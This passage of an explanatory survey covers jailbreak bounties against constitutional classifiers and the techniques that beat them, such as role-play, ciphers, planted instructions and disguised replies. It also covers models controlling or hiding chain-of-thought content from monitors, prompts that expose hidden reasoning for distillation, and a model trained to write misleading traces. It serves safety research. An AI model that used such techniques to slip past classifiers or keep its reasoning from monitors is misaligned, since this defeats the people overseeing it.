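The prototype had been far less practical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but it had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by 183 active participants. Anthropic had offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a domain. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

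Participants tried DAN-style templates and role-play, among other methods. In the best reports, they mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent or drew out long replies that scored well because of their length. None of the successful attempts used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful purpose obvious. This is the most relevant result for unrestricted personas, because DAN changes the model's supposed identity but usually leaves the question intact.

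Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted about 3,700 hours of effort and 339 participants who got past at least one question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

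Role-play was among the most successful strategies, along with ciphers, harmless substitutes for incriminating words, and planted instructions. The framing therefore still matters when a classifier is used, though Anthropic gives no figure for role-play alone. The challenge was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have responded to successful attacks.

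### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request, like Maya's "seven". This worked because the output classifier never saw the request.

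The researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It resisted attacks better but took 50% more compute to run. To make up for this, they used a lighter classifier to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because an alarm triggers a closer check rather than a refusal.

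In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula that reuses the activations the answering model has already computed:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful. The score is a weighted sum of activations, like a projection onto the assistant axis, but the probe doesn't change the activations.

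Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. A harmful reply and a harmless one can open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe's scores for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word wouldn't block a reply.

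The probe takes almost no computation. In the paper's worked example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

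$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose Maya asks for a murder mystery set in a laboratory. Mentions of poison raise the probe's score to 2, which triggers the second stage. The classifier processes the request and the story, finds no usable chemistry and gives a score of −4. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, which corresponds to about a 33% probability of harm. If the threshold were 50%, the story would continue.

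On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together clearly outperformed both because they make different mistakes. A probe may also work during role-play, because Chowdhury and colleagues found strong internal signs of harmfulness while models were reading role-play requests.

Other companies use or study similar arrangements. OpenAI's systems begin with a light filter that checks the topic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses earlier work in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the larger model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

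### The figures for the 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Cost of the safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
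| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Participants spent about 1,700 hours attacking the last design, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design adds roughly 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

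The improvement in security is less certain because it is based on very few successful attacks. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

The probe greatly reduced the compute needed for screening, but it doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. However, the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

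### Harmless fiction

A classifier could mistake fiction for a disguised harmful request, for example when a thriller writer needs a convincing chemist or a game designer needs a villain with a plan. How often this happens is unknown, because Anthropic's researchers measured wrongful blocking on general traffic and chemistry, but not on fiction.

Classifiers with a low average rate of wrongful blocking can still have a much higher rate on some subjects, as the chemistry results show. The first version wrongly blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, about nine times the increase across all traffic. On GPQA's chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%. The same could happen with fiction. If stories about poisons or laboratories made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal by the 2026 system, it would block one such story in 20.

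Some harmless writing also resembles the evasion that classifiers look for. The 2025 input classifier's instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of the content. A literal reading of that rule would include a fantasy author explaining the grammar of Elvish.

Providers can partly choose how many legitimate requests their classifiers block. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that more legitimate requests would be blocked.

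The answering model follows broader rules of its own. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Its 2025 versions permit sensitive material such as gore in suitable creative contexts, but separately bar detailed, actionable instructions for serious harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats refusing to engage with fiction as a form of excessive caution, and tells Claude to weigh the value of a realistic crime story against the harm its details could do. Businesses that build on Claude may give it a persona, but may not use one to make it abandon its principles. Under rules like these, a story can include a poisoning as long as it doesn't contain a working method.

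### Topics and services without a screen

A constitutional classifier covers only the topics its rules prohibit. The rules for the chemical-weapons version list other crimes, including phishing, ransomware and counterfeiting, as "harmless" so that the classifier learns a sharp boundary. A persona prompt that asks for a phishing email would therefore pass this classifier, and only the model's refusal training or another safeguard could stop it. The provider needs further rules and training data for each additional kind of content. Detecting attempts to extract hidden reasoning is a separate task.

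Sharma and colleagues chose this narrow focus on weapons because an amateur would need many correct, detailed answers to make one, so a screen can help even if a few answers get through. Their example is a 50-step process that fails if any step fails. Under generous assumptions about the attacker, the classifiers cut the chance of success by a factor of about 100,000. The researchers call the calculation illustrative, since real attackers can notice mistakes and ask again. It also doesn't apply to a hateful post or a fake news story, where one successful reply is enough.

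The classifier must also be running and properly connected. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. During the prototype test, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, so one of them briefly appeared to have a universal jailbreak. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the classifier, just as they can leave out activation capping.

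### New universal jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that preceded the probe, although bounty participants had found none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, but their success shows that a system can still be vulnerable when nobody wins the bounty.

Government testers had already found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic says led to a fundamental change in the safeguards rather than just a patch. The same testers misled early classifiers with planted text. A classifier doesn't play the role that the prompt describes, but it is still a language model reading text the attacker chose.

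The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The attack also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It is hard to stop by judging one exchange at a time, so the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Anthropic now has its own automated attacker, called Anvil. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, Anthropic compared Anvil with the best human entries on eight bounty challenges, each against three generations of classifiers used in its products. Anvil did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

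People working by hand found these classifiers difficult to bypass. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a biological-weapons bounty in which participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three more. Automated search greatly reduces this labour, both for attackers and for companies looking for their own weaknesses. But it can require many attempts, and the provider may notice and investigate an outsider whose account repeatedly triggers the classifiers.

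## Private reasoning and reasoning written for an imagined model

The persona prompts in the earlier sections change who a model speaks as. The other two framings from the surprise-party example concern where its reasoning appears. Maya can ask the family assistant to think privately and reply only with a time, or she can ask it for the inner notes of PartyBot, an invented assistant. The first request works only if the model can choose what goes into its trace and what goes into its answer. The second produces text that looks like hidden reasoning but may not be.

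### Can a model control its own trace?

Maya's first request tells the model to reply only with a time and to think privately. The model can follow the first instruction by writing less in its final answer. It has little control over whether its thinking is private, because the service decides who sees the reasoning trace. Asking for private thought therefore doesn't make the trace more private or let Maya see it.

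The model could still influence what it writes in the trace. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. Their test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. According to LessWrong user abhayesian's summary of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its output.

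Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (*ReasonIF*, 2025) had found a similar gap in six open-weight models. They combined 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of instruction, and applied each instruction once to the trace and once to the answer. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. No model wrote its trace entirely in capitals or in JSON when told to. The models complied more often when told which language to reason in, and DeepSeek-R1 always did.

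Some of the 15.6% is due to chance, because a model that ignored every instruction and reasoned in English would still score roughly 6%. The researchers set each word limit so that a model ignoring it would pass about a fifth of the time, and English was one of the seven languages they could request.

In these failures, the model often mentions the instruction in its trace and then breaks it. When Kwon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, it began its trace by restating the request and exceeded the limit before it reached the sum, though its final answer, 15, was correct.

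### The first word of the trace

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) traced much of the problem to how reasoning begins. In two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the first token of the trace was "Okay" or "Alright" with a combined probability above 99.99%. Opening with "Okay" breaks an instruction to write in capitals or to number each sentence. For instructions of this kind, about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at the first word.

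The instructions made suitable openings more likely, but the average probability of such an opening stayed below 0.25%. When the researchers blocked the two usual opening words, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% on Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% on OLMo. Adding an example of a compliant trace raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. The low control measured in earlier tests was therefore partly due to difficulty getting started. A model could open with "Okay" as usual and still mislead a reader later.

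Giving the model the first few words of a compliant trace helped it much less when the instruction was to avoid a word than when it was to write in a given style. Across twelve models, those better at adding text or changing its style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. If Omar's family's service displayed traces, the assistant could keep his secret only by reasoning about Saturday without mentioning the party. The same difficulty arises when the secret is somebody's personal data.

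A model can also avoid a word without hiding the idea. In a research note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) describes a physics problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to reason without the word "uncertainty". It did so by never naming the principle, but a physicist reading the trace would presumably have recognised it. Counting such traces as successes overstates how well a model can conceal what it is thinking about.

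### Control is increasing

The low rates don't look permanent. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open-weight models, each on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Average compliance on CoT-Control, which was not the source of the training instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Training on so few examples is unlikely to teach a new skill, so the models probably already had some unused ability.

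abhayesian describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Adding one learned direction to the activations of gpt-oss-20b raised compliance with unfamiliar formatting instructions from 1.6% to 14.3%, about as much as retraining did. The direction mostly made the model attend more to the words that specified the format. An AI agent designed and ran the experiment, and the people who published it didn't review the code in detail, so it is weaker evidence than the METR note.

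Commercial models have become better at controlling their written reasoning without any known training to do so. Nishimura-Gasparian gives rates of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and writes that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

If models had more control over their reasoning traces, a request to think privately would work a little more as its wording suggests. But developers read traces to catch misbehaviour, and a model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. Van Deventer and colleagues tested whether models with more control are harder to monitor and found no consistent pattern. On one set of physics questions, models that were good at adding text or changing its style were easier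 to monitor, while those that were good at leaving things out were harder. These associations are tentative because the study covered only twelve models.

### What PartyBot's notes could be

Suppose Maya makes the second request, and the assistant's reply includes half a page of PartyBot's private notes. There are three possibilities:

- **Invented reasoning.** The assistant has written what a party-planning AI might plausibly think, in the way it would write a detective's thoughts.
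- **Relocated reasoning.** The assistant is working on a real problem in the notes, such as how to fit dinner and a film into one evening. It would normally do this in its trace.
- **Copied reasoning.** The notes reproduce text from the assistant's own hidden trace.

Only copied reasoning is strictly a leak of hidden text, though a competitor might also find relocated reasoning useful. A single reply can mix copied, relocated and invented reasoning. A story about PartyBot requires little reasoning from the assistant, so any reasoning in it is most likely invented unless there is evidence otherwise.

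The easiest check is the count of reasoning tokens, which services commonly report with each reply. If the notes are 300 tokens long and the service reports no reasoning tokens, there was no trace to copy. If it reports 2,000, the notes can't be a complete copy, though they could be an extract or a summary. A count near 300 is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, because invented notes can happen to be the same length.

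Researchers can also check whether the notes help the model get the right answer. A model generates text in order, so notes that come after the answer can't have contributed to it. If the notes come first, researchers can turn off the model's usual reasoning and compare its accuracy on many problems with and without them. Accuracy should rise if the notes contain relocated reasoning and change little if they are decorative.

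In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) got models to write reasoning in a visible part of the output while the ordinary reasoning mode was off. This improved both models' results on competition maths. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% of the problems with no reasoning, 91.3% with visible reasoning and 97.5% with its ordinary hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 72.5%, 85.0% and 86.3%.

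When the researchers made the much simpler request that Sol reason step by step in its reply, its accuracy on one maths competition rose from 39.4% to 60.6%. Ordinary users have made such requests for years. Sol's reasoning mode was off, so the result doesn't mean that it revealed a hidden trace.

Relocated reasoning can still matter to a provider that wants to protect its models from distillation. Luo and colleagues gave one model's reasoning, without its final answer, to another model solving the same problem. Reasoning from Sol and Opus let every recipient do almost as well as the model that wrote it. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much terser and helped weaker recipients less. The researchers didn't train any model on this text, so they haven't shown that it works for distillation. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

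### Comparing the visible text with the trace

To identify a copy, a researcher needs the original, which usually means testing an open-weight model. One common measure of similarity, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form, it is:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

Here $\text{LCS}(a,b)$ is the number of words in that shared series, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of words in the two texts. Suppose the hidden trace is "party Saturday at seven so say nothing" and PartyBot's notes are "the party is Saturday at seven". The shared series is "party Saturday at seven", so the score is 2 × 4 / (7 + 6), or about 0.62. Identical texts score 1.

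Two texts about the same problem will share words anyway, so Luo and colleagues set a baseline by having each of two open-weight models solve the same problems repeatedly. Two ordinary traces by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.198 on average. An ordinary trace and a piece of relocated reasoning scored 0.188, so the relocated text resembled an ordinary trace almost as much as a second ordinary trace would. For GLM-5.2, the scores were 0.196 and 0.171. One would expect scores like these if the relocated text was new reasoning of the model's usual kind, since a copy should have scored far higher.

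*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes Reasoning Exposure Prompting, which got models to put reasoning in their visible answers by showing them examples from another model. Reasoning mode was on in this case, so each reply also had a hidden trace. The researchers recorded that trace, the visible reasoning, and the trace the model wrote when asked the same question normally. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores for six open-weight models.

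| Model | Visible reasoning and the trace behind it | Normal trace and the trace behind the visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.421 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.188 | 0.248 |

In the first four models, the visible reasoning was much more similar to the hidden trace than two traces for the same question were to each other, so these models probably copied much of what they had just written. In the last two, the similarity was below that baseline. Their visible reasoning looks more like a new or shortened account, although short texts also tend to score lower on this measure, and gpt-oss-20b wrote only about 200 tokens.

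Lu and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B essentially immune because its visible reasoning had little in common with its normal trace. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether someone could collect the model's usual reasoning. But the table suggests that the prompt changed how the model reasoned, and that the model revealed much of the hidden trace for that reply. A provider that promised to keep every trace private would still count this as a failure.

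Lu and colleagues used the exposed reasoning for distillation. Averaged over several maths and programming tests, a small model trained on it reached 96.7% of the performance it got from training on the real traces. Two defences that changed or screened the prompt made little difference. Training the attacked model to resist cut the similarity between visible and hidden reasoning to about a third on Qwen3-14B, but the share of answers that matched the expected ones also fell, from 33.8% to 13.3%. The researchers deliberately left commercial services out of the study.

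With a closed model, an outsider normally can't compare the output with the original reasoning, apart from cases such as a 2026 flaw that let researchers replay encrypted reasoning. Accuracy, length and style can make it more plausible that the output is relocated reasoning or a copy, but they can't prove either. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Someone who posts the "secret thoughts" of a commercial chatbot after an imagined-model request usually has even less evidence, with neither an accuracy test nor a token count.

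### Why a true copy may not explain the answer

If Maya does obtain an exact copy of the assistant's trace, she knows what the model wrote before it answered, but the trace may not include everything that influenced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that the hints swayed the models, which often didn't mention them in their traces. Someone reading such a trace would see an argument for the chosen option but no sign of the hint.

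Newer models can do the same. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted the model's answers, but the reasons in its reasoning traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged this kind of influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A final answer may therefore contain evidence of an influence that is missing from the private reasoning.

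Some of a model's computation leaves no readable text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer arithmetic and multiplication problems without writing their reasoning. They then inserted the same meaningless filler before every answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. It contained no information about the problem, so a perfect copy of the text before the answer would not explain the improvement.

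The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 a hidden rule. It had to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd, so it had to work out whether the product was odd before writing it. It correctly replied "N/A" to 33.5% of the problems with odd products without filler, and to 44.5% with filler. Filler produced no gain distinguishable from chance on two harder rules. Some models in the study didn't benefit from filler, and the researchers don't claim to know exactly how it helps.

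Training can make a trace misleading. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving school maths problems while writing reasoning that would lead another model to the wrong answer. Qwen learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and argue falsely for a different answer, then give the correct one as its final answer. A reader with an exact copy of the trace would probably have believed the false argument. The researchers had to reward Qwen for this behaviour to produce it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary traces are misleading in this way.

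Traces still have some value as evidence despite these experiments. The hints and hidden rules concern small influences that a model can handle without writing anything down, and the filler helped far less than real reasoning does. On hard problems, a model relies heavily on the text it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the maths test fell from 97.5% to 25.0% when it couldn't reason, which is difficult to explain otherwise. A copied trace is good evidence of the steps a model wrote on such a problem, but weaker evidence of why it preferred one answer to another when both were easy to reach.

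A developer looking for hidden motives needs a faithful trace, but a competitor trying to improve another model does not, because reasoning can help with that even if it leaves out some of what influenced the original answer.

### Harmful requests

All the tests of control, relocation and copying in this section used harmless questions, mostly from maths and science benchmarks, so they don't measure how often a request to think privately, or to write an imagined model's notes, gets a model to answer something it should refuse. The closest measurements come from the older jailbreak studies. Wei and colleagues tried banning refusal wording, which resembles an order to show only the answer, and the simulated AIs in Yu and colleagues' study resemble PartyBot. Both teams tested models that are now several generations old, and neither prompt type is quite the same as Maya's.

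If an imagined model's notes contained working instructions for something dangerous, those instructions could do much the same harm whether the assistant had invented them, moved them from elsewhere or copied them.

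## Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

A model can also write harmful material in its real reasoning trace and then refuse in its final answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its trace, then declines to help in its answer. Anyone who can read the trace still gets the information the model left out of its answer, just as Maya learned about the party from the family assistant's trace.

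A safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning because a reasoning model may refuse late. A chat model without a trace usually refuses in its first words, but a reasoning model can restate the request and consider how someone might carry it out before judging whether to help. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused requests that it concluded were unsafe in its trace and answered the rest. Training that mostly rewards the final answer does little to discourage late refusals.

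### The TRACE benchmark

Wu and colleagues built TRACE from 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a public collection, and cover nine kinds of risk. They use ten attack strategies, such as splitting a request into pieces and embedding them in code. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The researchers gave the prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and an "abliterated" copy of each, edited to suppress refusals. After discarding outputs that lacked a trace or an answer, they had 5,000 left. Three larger models then labelled each prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and quoted the passage that justified each label. A quotation counted only if it matched the text word for word, and people reviewed the cases that had no valid quotation.

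The final labels mark 46% of traces and 45% of answers as unsafe. Those totals can't show how often an unsafe trace preceded a safe answer. They would be the same if 2% of outputs had an unsafe trace with a safe answer and 1% had the reverse, or if the figures were 20% and 19%. The cases could be counted from the published labels, but two of the four models had lost their normal refusals, so the count wouldn't give the rate for ordinary models.

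### The four combinations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do give the full breakdown in *SafeChain*, combining results from seven DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes. They tested the models on the direct questions from StrongREJECT and a set of jailbreak prompts called WildJailbreak, and used the guard model Llama Guard to classify the traces and answers separately.

| Trace | Final answer | In the surprise-party example | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
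|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The assistant notes that Saturday is private, then declines | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | It goes over the party plans, then declines | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | It plans a speech for the butler, who then gives the time | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | It gives the time in both | 34.8% | 36.5% |

About 35% of the safe answers to the direct questions had an unsafe reasoning trace behind them, compared with about 14% of the safe answers to the jailbreak prompts. A test of the answers alone would have passed all of these.

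It is unclear whether jailbreaks generally make such trace-only leaks rarer, but Zhou and colleagues found a much wider gap between the safety of DeepSeek-R1's answers and traces with jailbreaks than with ordinary harmful requests. For ordinary requests from a collection called AIR-Bench, GPT-4o judged 51.6% of answers and 48.5% of traces safe. For jailbreaks, it judged 33.2% of answers and 18.9% of traces safe.

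These models are now nearly two years old. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and a trace or answer counted as unsafe if its average score on any principle was at least 4. Unsafe traces with safe answers made up 0.02% of outputs for gpt-oss-20b, 0.08% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.05% for DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small open model.

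The drop from 22% to under 1% in most models isn't evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored only 0.06% in the newer study. That study included many prompts that drew mild responses, and it counted only severe violations. The figures for Gemini and Claude may also be too low, because the researchers were probably grading summaries instead of full traces.

Six of the 15 models more often did the reverse, giving an unsafe answer after a trace that looked safe. In one example, GLM-Z1-9B was asked for recipes that might exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. It sorted possible items into categories in its trace, but its answer included instructions for improvised weapons. Fictional framing can therefore produce a harmful answer with little warning in the trace.

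### How well guard models detect unsafe traces

A provider that displays traces can have a guard model check them first. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on TRACE and scored them with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and $R$ is recall, the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. A guard that flagged every trace in TRACE would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.46, which gives an F1 of about 63%.

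| Guard model | Prompts | Final answers | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 69.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 70.5% | 66.3% |

Fourteen of the guards did best on prompts and worst on traces. On traces, six scored below the 63% that a guard would get by flagging everything.

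Even the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, would be hard to use as an automatic filter. It missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. At these rates, if one trace in a hundred on a real service were unsafe, about 95% of its warnings would be false alarms. That figure might be lower in practice, since TRACE's safe traces include responses to harmful prompts and may be harder to judge than everyday ones.

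Detection was much worse on prompts that hid the request in Base64 or a similar code. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on traces fell to 38.9%, and two versions of Qwen3Guard scored zero. This fits the argument by Wei and colleagues that a safeguard has to be as capable as the model it protects.

The 2025 study *ReasoningShield*, by Li and colleagues, found a larger gap between how well moderation tools perform on answers and on traces. Three experts labelled 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, about half of them unsafe. The paper gives results for six moderation tools on three of those models. Every tool did worse on traces than on answers for all three models, by an average of 16 points. The worst case was the first version of Llama Guard, whose F1 score on Grok 3 fell from 42.1% for answers to 6.9% for traces.

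Better guards explain part of the smaller gap in TRACE. Llama Guard 4 lost 15 to 22 points in the older study and 12 in TRACE, while the newer YuFeng-XGuard-8B lost only 2. The two studies also used different models to write the traces, and an abliterated model's harmful traces may be easier to detect because they are less likely to end with a refusal.

Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how reasoning traces are written. Traces are often much longer than answers, and they go back and forth, frequently using "wait" and "however". One harmful step can sit in the middle of harmless text, and a safe conclusion can cause a tool trained on short questions and answers to misclassify the trace.

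The researchers trained two small guards on 7,000 labelled traces. The larger one scored 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on traces from commercial models, which weren't in its training data. Instructions alone also helped GPT-4o. Its score on the open models' traces rose from 76.0% to 87.8% when the researchers told it to check the reasoning sentence by sentence and warned it that a refusal at the end doesn't make the earlier text safe. But Gemma 3's score fell from 81.6% to 73.7% with the same instructions. Wu and colleagues didn't include the ReasoningShield guards in their test, so we can't compare them directly with YuFeng-XGuard.

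A person who reviews a flagged trace also needs to know where the problem is. Wu and colleagues compared the guards' explanations with the passages quoted in TRACE's labels and found very little overlap in wording, with a top score of 14.9% for traces. This measure gives low scores even to accurate paraphrases. People who checked the larger ReasoningShield guard's explanations found that it had identified relevant evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces.

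### Usable detail or a mention of the topic

An "unsafe" reasoning trace can contain anything from working instructions to a vague hint. In *ReasoningShield*, Li and colleagues called a trace harmful if it contained actionable detail, such as step-by-step guidance, and potentially harmful if it gave only partial or conceptual information. Human annotators labeled 628 (65%) of the 962 risky traces in the test set as harmful. The researchers deliberately balanced the set across the levels, so 65% isn't a natural rate, but the count does show that actionable detail appeared in many traces from models of that period.

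Zhou and colleagues found both kinds behind DeepSeek-R1's safer answers. In the more serious cases, the model worked out techniques that would help with the request and refused only at the end. In the milder ones, it noticed the risk early and looked for a safer way to respond, but mentioned some general information along the way. One of their serious examples is a request to break into the United Nations' network. The excerpt they print from the trace mentions phishing and attacks through contractors, which is closer to general knowledge than to a plan.

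None of these studies tested whether the instructions in a trace would work. As with jailbroken answers, specific instructions may still be wrong. A trace may be less reliable than an answer because it includes ideas that the model later rejects, and a reader without expertise might not know which steps to ignore. The evidence best supports the conclusion that some traces contain instructions that look usable to trained annotators, but it is unknown how often those instructions would help someone do harm.

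### Why developers hesitate to train the trace

Penalising a model during training for unsafe content in its trace could remove the harmful reasoning or only hide it. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer working through harmful detail, or by still doing so but leaving the detail out of the trace or describing it in milder words. Because the penalty applies to the text, both traces would look clean and earn the same reward.

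Suppose Omar penalises the family assistant for every mention of the party in its trace. The assistant might stop going over the plans there, or it might start calling the party "the usual Saturday matter". If it later began hinting to Maya about the party, Omar would be less likely to notice from the trace. Developers face the same problem when they read traces to catch deception or sabotage, because training that makes the traces look safe may also remove the signs they are looking for.

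Training changed what the models wrote in their traces in experiments by Baherwani and colleagues and by Nishimura-Gasparian, which makes this worry plausible. But neither experiment trained a model to make its reasoning look safe, so it is unclear whether safety training would hide anything.

The main argument for training the trace is that a model can talk itself into complying, so safer reasoning should lead to safer behaviour. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) partly supports this. The researchers inserted flawed steps halfway through models' reasoning and tracked internal activity related to safety. In hard cases, the change persisted and influenced the outcome, but in easy cases the models soon returned to their original course, which suggests that the written reasoning was mostly a justification. The evidence on hard cases is thin because few remained after filtering.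 If the distinction holds, training the trace would improve decisions in hard cases but only change the written reasoning in easy ones.

A provider can avoid the dilemma by leaving the trace untrained and either hiding it or screening it before display. Hiding the trace no longer protects users if it leaks, and a 2026 flaw let researchers recover hazardous content from traces that providers had encrypted. Neither option works for open-weight models, because whoever runs them can read everything, so the case for making the reasoning itself safer is stronger for those models.

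### Methods that make reasoning safer

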